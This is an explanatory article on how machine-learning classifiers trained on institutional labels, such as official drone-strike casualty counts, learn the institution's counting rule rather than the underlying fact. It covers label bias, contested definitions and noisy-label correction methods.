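# Training AI on labels that encode a contested institutional definition

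## Labels, ground truth and disputed definitions

In supervised learning, developers collect cases that already have an answer, called a label, and an algorithm adjusts a model until the model can produce the label from the other information about each case. In some of the most consequential uses, the labels come from an institution with its own disputed definition, such as an army that decides which of the dead were militants, a police force whose arrests stand in for crimes, or an online platform that decides which posts are extremist. A model trained on such labels may learn the institution's rule for applying a word rather than what most people take the word to mean.

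### Training and the held-out test

Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* illustrates labelled data with a small table. Each row gives a temperature, a humidity and an air pressure, followed by students' results on a test. The weather readings are the features, or input variables, and the test result is the label. A row that has both is a labelled example. In a spam filter, the features might be the words of an email, and the label would be "spam" or "not spam".

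During training, the model predicts labels for a batch of examples, and a formula called a loss function measures how far the predictions are from the labels. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with the next batch, often going through the whole dataset many times. In the basic method, the algorithm has no other information about the right answer, so it adjusts the parameters using the same calculation whether a label is right or wrong.

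A model could do well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers keep some examples back to test it. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes the usual process, in which developers split a dataset into training and testing data, compare candidate models on a further reserved slice, and use the testing data only at the end. This final test shows whether the model generalises, meaning that it predicts correctly on examples it has not seen before. But the held-out examples normally come from the same dataset, with labels from the same source. If an institution's rule miscounts some kind of case in the training data, it also miscounts that kind of case in the testing data, and a model that has learned the miscount scores higher as a result.

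Practitioners call the labels they score a model against "ground truth". Google defines the term as "Reality. The thing that actually happened", and gives the example of a model that predicts whether a first-year university student will graduate within six years. The term does little harm in that example, because university records are a very good guide to who graduated. It is riskier for labels such as "militant" or "likely to commit another crime", because the dataset records somebody's decision about what happened.

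### Constructs, counting rules and defaults

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) proposed that machine learning adopt social scientists' vocabulary for this gap. A construct is an abstraction that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or the risk of reoffending. An operationalization is the method researchers choose for inferring a construct from things they can observe. Income is one possible operationalization of socioeconomic status, but it ranks a wealthy artist with a low income too low. Here, "construct" also covers anything else a label ought to stand for, including events that somebody could in principle have witnessed. A proxy label is a recorded outcome that developers use in place of the construct.

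An institution usually decides which cases belong in a category by a counting rule, written or unwritten, rather than leaving the decision to each clerk. The default rule is the part of the counting rule that applies when evidence is missing. Where evidence is usually missing, the default rule can determine most of the labels.

Suppose an army's analysts are labelling the people killed in an air strike on a compound, and the construct is whether each of them was taking part in the fighting. The analysts record as a militant anyone they saw carrying a weapon or knew to belong to an armed group. If they know only the age and sex of the remaining men, they could count them by default as militants or as civilians until someone shows otherwise. The two defaults can produce very different totals from the same footage without any analyst making a mistake, and a choice of this kind is central to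 the dispute over US drone-strike casualties.

In policing, the default label is easier to overlook. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants in the US justice system for their risk of reoffending. Its documentation, which Jacobs and Wallach quote, defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". This definition uses arrest as a proxy label for committing another crime. Someone who reoffends but isn't arrested is therefore counted as not having reoffended, only because no record exists.

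A platform's policy defines the forbidden category and reviewers apply it to posts, but they cannot review every post. If developers then take their examples of acceptable content from unreviewed posts, they are treating those posts as acceptable by default, a rule that may not appear in any policy.

X stands for the features, Y for the construct, and Y' (read "Y prime") for the institution's label. For a defendant, X might include her age and criminal record, Y is whether she commits another crime within two years, and Y' is whether the police arrest her for one. Suresh and Guttag draw nearly the same distinction with different symbols. Developers want a function f that predicts Y from X, but the function they get predicts Y' from the features they have. Testing it on held-out data therefore estimates the probability that f(X) = Y', although developers want to know the probability that f(X)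 = Y.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 released defendants commit new crimes, and that the police arrest 200 of those 300 and nobody else. A model that predicted every arrest correctly would score 100 per cent on the held-out test, but it would wrongly mark the other 100 offenders as safe. The dataset would not reveal these errors because it does not record who committed new crimes.

When the label Y' differs from the construct Y, does a model learn the construct, the institution's rule, or a mixture of the two? And how can an evaluator tell, when the ordinary test compares the model only with Y'? The answers depend on why the label and the construct differ.

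### Random error

In the mildest case, a fact exists and the label is sometimes wrong by accident. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of measuring a person's height many times with a ruler. The readings differ slightly because the angle of the ruler varies or the eye slips. Each reading equals the true height plus an error, and if the errors aren't biased in either direction, the average reading approaches the true height as the number of readings grows.

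*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to human labelling. It divides an annotator's error into three parts, which come from the difficulty of the item, the annotator's lack of expertise or leaning towards one answer, and the circumstances of the moment. In the paper's example, an annotator correctly marks as true the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth, then marks it false on a second occasion, perhaps out of tiredness. This error behaves like the ruler's, unlike the same annotator's error on a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures, which the annotator rejects twice and a colleague with more medical knowledge accepts twice.

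Purely random labelling error can bias a model even when there is plenty of data. Chew and colleagues cite research in which even modest rates of wrong labels bias a model's estimates, and other work in which unsystematic errors in individual labels still produce systematic bias after training. Suresh and Guttag hold that, despite random error, a model's parameters converge with enough data on the values that correct measurements would have given, but this does not hold in general. For yes-or-no labels, this is partly because an error on a true "yes" can only change it to a "no". If one label in ten flips at random, about 90 per cent of the labels will be positive in a group of truly positive cases, and about 10 per cent in a group of truly negative ones. A model fitted to those labels gives probabilities squeezed towards the middle, although it can still rank the cases in the right order.

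### Label bias

Jacobs and Wallach contrast heights measured with a ruler, where errors can average out, with heights reported on dating websites. A study by Toma and colleagues found that both sexes exaggerate their height on these sites, but men do so more often and by more. Averaging a million profiles would therefore give a precise but wrong answer. Label bias is a systematic difference of this kind between Y' and Y, so collecting more labels under the same rule does not remove it.

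Suresh and Guttag describe two imaginary engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses too many smiling women, so she collects more pictures of women, which improves the detector. The other has a model that rates job candidates and seldom rates women as suitable. He also collects more examples of women, but the model doesn't improve because his labels are human assessors' ratings, and the new ratings carry the same prejudice as the old ones.

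Researchers often look for labelling errors by checking where annotators disagree. This method can miss errors caused by a shared institutional rule, because annotators who all apply the same counting rule agree even when it gives the wrong answer. In Chew and colleagues' terms, the error then belongs to the item rather than to any annotator, and someone who has only the labels cannot tell it from a correct label.

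Measurements are reliable if similar inputs give similar outputs, and valid to the extent that they capture the construct. An army or a court with a clear rule and well-trained staff can produce labels that are highly reliable but have low validity. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects, several of which work as practical checks. Content validity is whether the measurement includes everything relevant to the construct and nothing else, a standard that arrest data cannot meet for crime. Convergent validity is agreement with other measurements of the same construct. COMPAS scores would probably correlate with the scores of rival tools that also rely on arrests, but that agreement would not be a good reason for confidence. Predictive validity, which a held-out test does not establish, is whether the measurements predict related facts that played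 no part in producing them. The scheme has since spread beyond fairness research, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies it to language models used as judges.

Jacobs and Wallach retell a medical case in which researchers checked a proxy against separate data. US healthcare providers used models to choose patients for extra care, and many of the models predicted future costs as a proxy for future needs. Obermeyer and colleagues compared one model's predictions with the patients' actual health, which the model had not used. Black patients were sicker than white patients with similar predicted costs, because patients with less access to care have lower costs for the same illness. Only 18 per cent of the patients the model selected were Black. The finding depended on having health records as well as cost data.

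### Disputed definitions

Random error and label bias both presuppose a fact that the label gets wrong. For some categories, no such fact is wholly independent of the institution. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, Searle (1995) separates brute facts, such as the presence of snow near the summit of Everest, from institutional facts, such as a piece of paper's being a five-dollar bill. Institutional facts exist only because people maintain an institution, but they are not matters of opinion, and anyone who doubts that the bill is money is mistaken. Searle traces such facts to rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C", where X is a thing and Y is the status it acquires. Bills from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing count as money in the United States, and groups on a government's designation list likewise count as proscribed under its law. In a later essay, *Human Social Reality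 and Language*, Searle describes the speech acts that create such statuses as declarations, which make something the case by representing it as being the case, as when a chairman adjourns a meeting by announcing that it is adjourned.

If the construct is "proscribed in this country on this date", the labels match it apart from clerical errors, and a model that reproduces the list is correct. The problem arises when someone reads the same label as "terrorist" or "extremist" without qualification, which Searle's theory does not justify. The theory also holds that institutional facts depend on collective acceptance. In *Searle's Theory of Social Reality and Some Social Reality*, Han objects that dictatorships create and maintain such facts without it. The objection has some force for designation lists, which can have full legal effect even though the people named on them rarely accept the judgement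 behind them.

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) calls a concept essentially contested when its proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes", sustained on each side by respectable arguments. Two people can settle whether a picture is painted in oils by examining the paint, because they agree on what the words mean. They may still disagree over whether it is a work of art, even if they share every fact about the picture, because they hold different views of how to use the term. Gallie also compares two kinds of sporting contest. In an ordinary league, the winners are the champions "by definition" until the next season. In a contest he imagines without points or judges, each team's supporters hail it as the true champions because they think it plays the game best by their own standards. A platform's enforcement record resembles the ordinary league table, so it cannot settle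 the public argument over who is really an extremist, which is closer to the imagined contest.

Gallie's account of contested concepts fits these labels imperfectly. He requires a contested concept to credit someone with a valued achievement, and his examples are art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life. "Extremist" is a term of condemnation, so it qualifies only by extension. He also takes seriously the worry that people in an endless dispute may be confusing two concepts, neither of which anyone would dispute once they were separated. This may explain part of the dispute over "militant". Whether someone belonged to an armed group and whether they were fighting at the time are different questions, each with its own evidence, and a dataset could carry a label for each. If people still disagree after the concepts are separated, a better codebook (the category definitions and instructions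 for annotators) will not end the dispute, because it can only fix whose definition the annotators follow.

*A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (Bäumler, Blöcher and colleagues, 2025) covers 28 English-language hate speech datasets. Legal definitions of hate speech vary by country, and platforms write their own, which are often vague. Researchers disagree about whether only protected groups can be targets, and about whether speech is hateful because of the speaker's intention, the content or the effect on the victim. The same label can therefore mean different things in different datasets, and a model that does well on one may do badly on another even if no annotator has made a mistake.

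Chew and colleagues address such cases with a second version of their model, in which the true label may differ between annotators. This helps when a dataset preserves several people's judgements, but developers often receive institutional labels as one decision per case, with no record of any disagreement. More modestly, Jacobs and Wallach ask people who measure a contested construct to state which understanding of it they have chosen, and to debate that choice openly as a question of values instead of leaving it implicit in the mathematics.

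A single tally of militants can contain all of these problems. A clerk mistypes an entry, a default rule counts unidentified men as militants, and analysts include a man who cooked for an armed group. An independent investigator with access to names, occupations and witnesses could correct the typing error and find many of the men the rule had wrongly counted. But even if the investigator proved that the last man was a cook, people would still disagree about whether he was a militant.

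## How official casualty counts decide who was a militant

The United States has kept official counts of the militants and civilians killed by its drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, often without knowing their names. Officials and independent monitors agree that the strikes killed more than 2,000 people between 2009 and 2015, but disagree about how many were civilians and how to classify unidentified men.

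### Signature strikes

In a signature strike, the attacker targets people for their pattern of behaviour without knowing who they are. In a "personality" strike, officials positively identify a particular person before they fire. The journalist Daniel Klaidman described in Newsweek how Barack Obama learned of signature strikes at a meeting with the CIA. Obama struggled to understand the idea, so the agency's deputy director, Steve Kappes, told him bluntly, "we can see that there are a lot of military-age males down there". A military-age male is a man or boy who looks old enough to fight.

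The practice began in 2008 under George W. Bush. An opinion article in The Intercept quotes the reporter Steve Coll, who wrote that new rules let drone operators fire at armed men of military age "engaged in or associated with suspicious activity", even if nobody knew who they were. According to Woods (2012), Obama kept the policy and had extended it to Yemen by May 2012. Woods was a reporter for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London newsroom that kept its own count of the strikes.

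After a signature strike, the analysts who classify the dead start with the evidence that led to the attack, such as the men's age, weapons and associates. If nobody later identifies the dead, the analysts may never have any other evidence.

### One strike, from the video to the press release

On 1 April 2018, Luul Dahir Mohamed, 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam accepted a lift in a pickup truck near El Buur, in central Somalia. A US special operations unit was watching the truck by drone. The Intercept (2023) obtained the military's investigation of what followed and interviewed relatives and Somali officials.

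The unit had spent months developing the target, so this may not strictly have been a signature strike. Its analysts logged each person who got into the truck as an "ADM", or adult male. They argued over whether there were four passengers or five, and none of them noticed a child. After the first missile hit the truck, Luul ran from it with Mariam. The analysts mistook them for a single survivor, and the unit fired again.

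The next day US Africa Command (AFRICOM), which runs American military operations in most of Africa, announced that it had killed five terrorists and no civilians. Investigators who reviewed the video concluded that one of the logged men had been "an Adult Female and child". Nobody passed this finding to headquarters, according to AFRICOM's *U.S. Africa Command commander-directed review reveals civilian casualties* (2019), which corrected the public count to four militants and two civilians a year after the strike. The analysts had given Luul the wrong label and missed Mariam altogether.

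Luul's brother had found five dead men at the scene. Somali sources told The Intercept that the driver was the local head of the police force run by al-Shabaab, the armed group that controls much of the region, and that another passenger collected its taxes. A poet and a village elder also had dealings with the group, but the sources weren't sure whether either was a member or, like most civilians in its territory, simply had to deal with it. They described the fifth man, a 20-year-old student called Yusuf Dahir Ali, as a civilian travelling home for the school holidays. AFRICOM's corrected total is six, one fewer than the seven people these sources counted, and it counts none of the men as civilians.

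AFRICOM has not published the rule it applied to these men. The record is consistent with analysts counting any man in a militants' vehicle as a militant until somebody showed otherwise. Secret intelligence about each passenger could also explain the record, but that is less plausible because the team could not agree on how many passengers there were.

### The rule reported in 2012

A default of this kind had become public six years earlier, in May 2012, when Jo Becker and Scott Shane of *The New York Times* reported that Obama had adopted a disputed method of counting civilian casualties. That month, ABC News' *President Obama's Difficult, Deadly Decisions on Counter-Terrorism in Spotlight* (2012) quoted the report's central passage, which said that the method "in effect counts all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants" unless specific intelligence cleared them after their deaths.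 The newspaper attributed this description to several administration officials. The words "in effect" suggest that the officials were explaining how the method worked in practice rather than reciting a written rule.

Woods at first attributed the method to Obama's administration, then published a correction saying that Bush's had introduced it. The method counted an unidentified dead man as a militant until intelligence cleared him, and the agencies best placed to gather that intelligence were part of the government that had killed him.

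Some officials complained to the White House about "false accounting." One, whose words The Intercept reprinted, called the method "guilt by association" and said it produced "deceptive" estimates. The official objected that if there were seven men, the agency assumed all seven were militants: "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are."

Other counterterrorism officials defended the method to the *Times* as simple logic, saying that people in an area of known terrorist activity, or with a senior al-Qaeda operative, were probably up to no good. Even if that is true, it doesn't justify the count. Suppose each of several strikes kills ten unidentified men, eight of them fighters. "Militant" is then the best guess about any one of the men, but an official who makes that guess about all ten will report no civilian deaths when there were two. The same error recurs with every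 strike, so counting more strikes does not correct this label bias.

Such a rule could help explain some official claims. Woods notes that the CIA said it had killed no non-combatants in Pakistan between May 2010 and September 2011, while the Bureau and others were collecting credible reports of civilian deaths.

### The government's reply

The fullest official answer came in July 2016 from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. Its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* covers 473 strikes between 20 January 2009 and the end of 2015, excluding those in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. It gives a death toll of 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants, but does not break these figures down by country or strike.

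ODNI denied that the government considered every military-aged male "in the vicinity of a target" a combatant. It also said that its range for non-combatant deaths included people about whom there was "an insufficient basis for assessing that the deceased is a combatant", so by its account the default was non-combatant.

Only the second statement contradicts the *Times*, which had reported that men were counted as combatants by default unless later intelligence cleared them. The two accounts could both be accurate if the practice changed between 2012 and 2016. ODNI said that its review processes had "evolved over time" but did not say how. The accounts could also both be accurate if analysts treated a man's age and his presence beside known militants as enough to call him a combatant, since the default would then have applied to few deaths.

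ODNI said that outside groups counted more civilians partly because they lacked the government's intelligence, which might show that a man they listed as a civilian belonged to an armed group. Analysts could consider whether his work for the group resembled a soldier's, whether he gave or carried out orders, and whether he had done things that "reliably connote meaningful integration into the group". They drew on video, intercepted communications, informants, local officials and press reports from before, during and after a strike. ODNI added that some outside estimates relied on local media in which terrorist organisations planted false stories. It acknowledged "inherent limitations" on precise counting in places that were dangerous to reach, and said that the government would consider credible new information and revise its assessments where appropriate.

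Much of this is reasonable, since someone working from newspaper reports can't know that a farmer also commanded a cell. But ODNI gave the public no way to check any particular case, and the El Buur investigation shows that both experienced and inexperienced analysts could badly misread the video.

ODNI defined non-combatants as people who may not be targeted under international law. It excluded members of a belligerent party to an armed conflict, people taking a direct part in hostilities, and anyone "targetable in the exercise of U.S. national self-defense". The first two groups are familiar from the law of war, though lawyers argue about their boundaries. ODNI did not explain what made a person targetable in self-defence.

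Someone is "targetable" only if the United States could lawfully attack them. A passer-by, or a man whom officials mistook for somebody else, was never targetable in this sense and should count as a non-combatant. If "targetable" meant only that the United States had chosen to attack someone, the definition would be circular, and every intended victim would be a combatant.

In practice, the same government judges who is a militant both before and after the strike, using a standard it has not published and often much of the same evidence. If officials target a group of men because of their behaviour and learn nothing more after killing them, they classify the dead using the same judgement that justified the attack. The count records a mistake only when new evidence overturns that judgement, and such evidence is hardest to find when nobody knows who the victims were. A low official figure for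 non-combatant deaths is therefore weak evidence that the targeting was accurate.

### Official and independent totals

Three organisations kept the best-known independent counts: the Bureau of Investigative Journalism; New America, a Washington think tank formerly called the New America Foundation; and Long War Journal, a website that follows jihadist groups. The Bureau drew on press reports, leaked documents, court papers and its own field investigations. Just Security's *New American Foundation (NAF) Data* (2016) reproduces New America's combined figures, and Long War Journal's *US government releases data on ‘counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities’* (2016) lists its own figures alongside ODNI's. Airwars, a British group that monitors air strikes and later took over the Bureau's data, published estimates for Yemen and Somalia under Obama.

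| Source of civilian count | Period | Pakistan | Yemen | Somalia | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODNI | 2009–2015 | not published | not published | not published | 64–116 |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | 2009–2015 | – | – | – | 380–801 |
| New America, in Just Security | 2009–June 2016 | – | – | – | 216–257 |
| Long War Journal | 2009–2015 | 100 | 107 | – | 207 (two countries) |
| Airwars | Obama presidency | – | 124 | under 10 | – |

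A dash means that this comparison uses no separate figure. The government's total also covers Libya. The gap was smaller in absolute terms the following year. Officials reported 53 strikes and one non-combatant death, while Purkiss, writing for the Bureau, reported 49 strikes and four to six civilian deaths.

For 2009 to 2015, the Bureau's minimum for civilian deaths is about six times the government's, but their minimum totals for everyone killed are close, at 2,753 and 2,436. These figures don't establish that both sides counted the same bodies and labelled them differently. The Bureau's minimum is 317 higher for all deaths and 316 higher for civilians, so officials could have labelled everyone they knew about as the Bureau did and missed some 300 civilians. They could also have labelled many civilians as combatants while missing some real combatants. Only evidence about individual cases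 can distinguish missed deaths from mislabelled ones, and at El Buur the analysts made both errors in one strike.

### Somalia

In March 2017 President Donald Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes, and their number rose sharply. Two years later, AFRICOM's *U.S. Africa Command Statement on Amnesty International Report* (2019) reported that 110 strikes since June 2017 had killed more than 800 terrorists. AFRICOM said its assessments had found no civilian casualties from any of its air strikes.

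It was responding to Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019), which investigated five incidents in the Lower Shabelle region and concluded that they had killed 14 civilians and injured eight. Amnesty's researchers interviewed 65 witnesses and survivors and examined satellite images and photographs. They could not visit the sites because Al-Shabaab controlled the area, banned camera phones and severely punished people it suspected of spying. They spoke to witnesses elsewhere, in person or over encrypted calls.

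AFRICOM confirmed that it had carried out strikes matching four of the incidents and said that the fifth did not match its records. It dismissed the reports of civilian deaths, citing "contradictory intelligence that cannot be disclosed". It also argued that al-Shabaab had an interest in inventing civilian casualties and coerced local people into supporting its claims. That is a fair reason to doubt a witness's account. But researchers from the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School found that AFRICOM had assessed 37 reports of civilian casualties in Somalia and Libya without interviewing a single civilian witness, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties*.

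AFRICOM's reasoning is partly public for one of Amnesty's cases. On 2 August 2018, a strike near the village of Gobanle killed four men in a vehicle, and AFRICOM announced that it had killed four terrorists. Amnesty's witnesses identified two of the men as well-diggers, both aged 58, and a third as an employee of a telecommunications company. The fourth was a suspected member of al-Shabaab. The Intercept later obtained an internal document in which AFRICOM's reviewers wrote that two of the four "were assessed as armed", and that "circumstantial factors" linked "the three adult males in the vehicle" to al-Shabaab. The reviewers did not explain those factors.

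The Intercept's reporter took this to mean that AFRICOM had labelled the fourth man a terrorist without linking him to the group. The phrase could also refer to the three men whom Amnesty called civilians, with the known suspect as the fourth. On that reading, AFRICOM had some reason for every label, but for at least one of Amnesty's three the reason was only an unexplained association. Under either reading, a model trained on AFRICOM's press releases would be given four men labelled as terrorists.

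Donald Bolduc, a retired brigadier general who commanded US special operations forces in Africa until June 2017, told Amnesty International that after Trump's order a person could be a lawful target based on age, sex, location and closeness to al-Shabaab. A military-age male would qualify if US forces saw him with known members in an area they considered sympathetic to the group. Bolduc defended including drivers, guards and people who brought food, saying "they are part of the network". AFRICOM replied that he had not described its targeting standards accurately, but would not say what they were.

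Bolduc had left his command before any of the five strikes, and he was describing whom the military could attack, not how it classified the dead. But under a definition like ODNI's, a man who could be targeted because of his company and location would usually also be counted as a combatant. Daphne Eviatar of Amnesty told The Intercept that the law requires the opposite default, under which an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must assume that he is.

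On 5 April 2019, 17 days after its reply to Amnesty, AFRICOM abandoned its claim of no civilian casualties and admitted the deaths of Luul and Mariam, which were not among Amnesty's cases. AFRICOM said it had found them during a review that its commander ordered partly because of interest from Amnesty and Congress. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Review Confirms Civilians Killed in 2019 Somalia Airstrike* reported that AFRICOM later admitted two more deaths, from a strike in February 2019.

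Between those two admissions, in early 2020, Airwars published a count for Somalia going back to 2007, which The Intercept reported. Airwars found 61 events of alleged civilian harm and considered the evidence good enough in 31 of them, which had killed between 71 and 139 civilians. At the time, AFRICOM admitted killing two. The Airwars count includes ground raids as well as air strikes, so it isn't directly comparable with the 110 strikes in AFRICOM's statement. But AFRICOM's figure of two also covered more than a decade of strikes and commando missions.

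### How the monitors count

Airwars has counting rules of its own, which it publishes. Airwars' *Methodology* defines the civilians it counts as non-combatants "taking no active part in hostilities". Its researchers collect claims from local news and social media, then grade each event by the strength of the evidence:

- **Confirmed:** a particular armed force has accepted responsibility for the harm.
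- **Fair:** two or more credible sources report civilian harm, and that force probably or certainly carried out an attack nearby on that date.
- **Weak:** only one source makes the claim, even if it includes names or photographs.
- **Contested:** more than one force may have been responsible.
- **Discounted:** researchers can show that the dead were combatants, that someone else was probably responsible, or that civilian casualties were unlikely.

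A sixth category covers strikes with no report of civilian harm. Airwars included only confirmed and fair events in its range of 71 to 139 deaths, so the range would leave out a real civilian death reported by only one source. But within fair events, the researchers largely depend on their sources' descriptions of the victims, and Airwars says it often cannot follow up or verify a claim. Some of its disagreement with the military may also come from their different definitions. Someone who belonged to an armed group but was not fighting is a combatant under ODNI's wording, but might be a civilian on a literal reading of Airwars' wording.

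Groups that monitor drone strikes can reach very different civilian death counts from similar media reports. *Counting Drone Strike Deaths* (Grut and Shah, 2012) compared three counts of civilians killed by drones in Pakistan in 2011. New America counted 3 to 9, Long War Journal 30 and the Bureau 68 to 157. Grut and Shah then reviewed the media reports these groups had cited and counted 72 to 155, including 52 identified by name. They traced the differences to practical choices, such as how many news sources each group used and whether it updated its figures as later reports came in.

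New America also had a separate category for people whose status was unknown. Adding its unknown deaths to its civilian deaths raises the minimum from 3 to about 30. The category avoids counting these people as militants or civilians by default, but a reader who looks only at the civilian column will miss them.

Grut and Shah did not present their recount as the true number of civilian deaths. Most of the press reports relied on anonymous Pakistani officials, and the media had no common definition of "militant". Outside evidence can also be false. Airwars' *The Covert Drone Wars Archive* reports that between 2011 and 2012 the Iranian broadcaster Press TV invented dozens of US drone strikes in Somalia and claimed they had killed as many as 1,500 civilians. The Bureau exposed the fabrication.

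### Named fighters in Gaza and boats at sea

Some militaries also keep records in which a man's age and location are not enough to count him as a militant. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported on an Israeli military intelligence database of named fighters in Gaza. As of May that year, it listed about 8,900 members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as dead or probably dead. By then, Gaza's health ministry had recorded about 53,000 deaths, so the named fighters made up about 17 per cent of the total. Israeli officials had publicly claimed that as many as 20,000 militants were dead. The Israeli military told the *Guardian* that the article's figures were incorrect.

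A list of names reverses the default reported in 2012, because an unidentified man does not count as a fighter. The list can therefore miss fighters nobody has identified, including any whose bodies remain under rubble. The journalists' conclusion that the other 83 per cent of the dead were civilians assumes that everyone not on the list was a civilian, although missing names alone can't easily explain the gap between 8,900 and 20,000.

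In September 2025, US forces began attacking boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that the government said were carrying drugs. The Trump administration told Congress that the United States was in a "non-international armed conflict" with drug cartels it had designated as terrorist organisations, and it called the dead "unlawful combatants". Many legal scholars reply that smuggling is a crime rather than an act of war, so even a guilty smuggler remains a civilian. Finding drugs in the wreckage would show what a boat was carrying, but not whether the people aboard were combatants. In October 2025, two men survived one of the strikes, and the United States sent them home to Colombia and Ecuador instead of detaining them. Ecuador released its citizen after prosecutors said they had no evidence that he had committed a crime there.

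## What a classifier learns from a disputed label

A developer could train a classifier on records like AFRICOM's to label people killed in later strikes as militants or civilians. Such classifiers usually give each case a score between 0 and 1. With enough data and suitable training, the score approaches P(Y'|X), the probability that the institution applies its label to a case with features X. The developer may read the score as P(Y|X), the probability that such a person really was a militant, but the training does not ensure that the two probabilities are equal.

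This happens because the model has to give the same score to all cases with identical features. Suppose that 100 of the dead have identical features, and that the army recorded 90 of them as militants. Under squared error and log loss, the two most common loss functions for this purpose, the total loss is lowest when the score is 0.9, regardless of what those 100 people were actually doing.

### A thousand deaths

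In a hypothetical example, an army's strikes kill 1,000 people, made up of 400 fighters (all men), 300 civilian men, and 300 civilian women and children. The army counts every man as a militant unless later evidence clears him, a method much like the one officials described to *The New York Times* in 2012. It clears 10 per cent of the civilian men, or 30 people, and no fighters. Its record therefore shows 670 militants and 330 civilians, when the strikes actually killed 400 fighters and 600 civilians.

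A model whose only inputs are age and sex will give each man a score of 670/700, or 95.7 per cent, and each woman or child a score of zero. The true probability that a given man was a fighter is 400/700, or 57.1 per cent.

Suppose the model also has a feature for conduct, "seen fighting". It is true of 80 per cent of the fighters, 10 per cent of the civilian men and none of the women and children. Officials clear civilian men at the same rate whether or not anyone saw them fighting.

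| Group | People | True fighters | Recorded militants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men seen fighting | 350 | 320 (91.4%) | 347 (99.1%) |
| Men not seen fighting | 350 | 80 (22.9%) | 323 (92.3%) |
| Women and children | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 670 |

Conduct is strong evidence of who was a fighter but very weak evidence of whom the army recorded as a militant. Both groups of men have scores far above one half, so a model trained on the record and given all these features classifies every man as a militant. It matches 97 per cent of the army's labels, differing only on the 30 cleared men. It correctly classifies 70 per cent of the dead, because it gets all 300 civilian men wrong.

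A different model might classify someone as a militant only if they were seen fighting. It would be correct for 89 per cent of the dead but match only 67.4 per cent of the army's labels. The other model would match far more of the labels in held-out records, so a developer comparing the two would choose it, even though it is wrong about every civilian man.

### Why more data does not help

If the model were trained on records of 70 million men, its score for a man would settle at almost exactly 95.7 per cent, no closer to the true 57.1 per cent.

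Im and Grigas (2023) proved a general version of this in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*. They compared a classifier trained on true labels with one trained in the same way on labels that are sometimes wrong, where the chance of an error can depend on both the features and the true label. Their upper limit on how much worse the second classifier performs has two parts. One shrinks to zero as the dataset grows, and the other is proportional to the rate of wrong labels and does not depend on the dataset's size.

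That upper limit can be very loose: with error rates as high as those in the invented example, it exceeds 100 per cent and so rules nothing out. The lower limit is more important. For any learning method, there is some situation in which its error stays above a level proportional to the average rate of wrong labels. Im and Grigas conclude that a developer needs either some correctly labelled examples or strong assumptions about how the errors arise.

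### Random noise and its correction

Suppose the army had no default rule, but its clerks wrongly recorded a random 270 of the 600 civilians as militants. The total would still be 670 militants, but about half of the errors would fall on women and children, because they make up half of the civilians. The record would show 76.4 per cent of the men and 45 per cent of the women and children as militants.

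This is class-conditional noise, meaning that the chance of an error depends on the true label but not on the features. Every civilian has a 45 per cent chance of a wrong label, and every fighter is labelled correctly. Anyone who knows those two rates can correct each score by subtracting 0.45 and dividing the result by 0.55. That turns 76.4 per cent back into 57.1 per cent for men, and 45 per cent back into zero for women and children.

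Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues built such a correction into the loss function in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). For each example, their method combines the loss for the recorded label with the loss for the opposite label. It weights the two so that, averaged over the random errors, the result equals the loss on the true label. On an artificial dataset, their methods were more than 88 per cent accurate even with 40 per cent of the labels corrupted.

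The army's default rule produces the same number of errors, but in a different place. A civilian man has a 90 per cent chance of a wrong label, and a civilian woman or child has none. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give the formula for the general case. Let m(x) be the chance that the institution misses a true case with features x, and w(x) the chance that it wrongly applies the label to a case that isn't one. Then:

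P(Y'|x) = (1 − m(x)) × P(Y|x) + w(x) × (1 − P(Y|x))

Solving for the truth gives:

P(Y|x) = (P(Y'|x) − w(x)) / (1 − m(x) − w(x))

For the men in the example, m is zero and w is 0.9, so the formula gives (0.957 − 0.9) / 0.1, or 57.1 per cent. In principle, a developer can correct label bias as well as random noise. But the correction needs the right error rates for every kind of person, and the record doesn't contain them. It shows that officials cleared 30 of 700 men. If those 30 were 10 per cent of the civilian men, 400 of the 700 were fighters. If they were 5 per cent, 100 were fighters, and if they were 20 per cent, 550 were.

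Unknown noise rates are a problem even for class-conditional noise. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that in practice a developer can tune the correction by cross-validation, which means trying several settings and testing each on held-back data. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (Bakshi and Maity, 2023) proves that a developer generally can't identify the best classifier from noisy labels alone, even if they know how common each true class is. The only exception is a problem with exactly two equally common classes, and a developer who has only the noisy labels can't check whether that exception applies.

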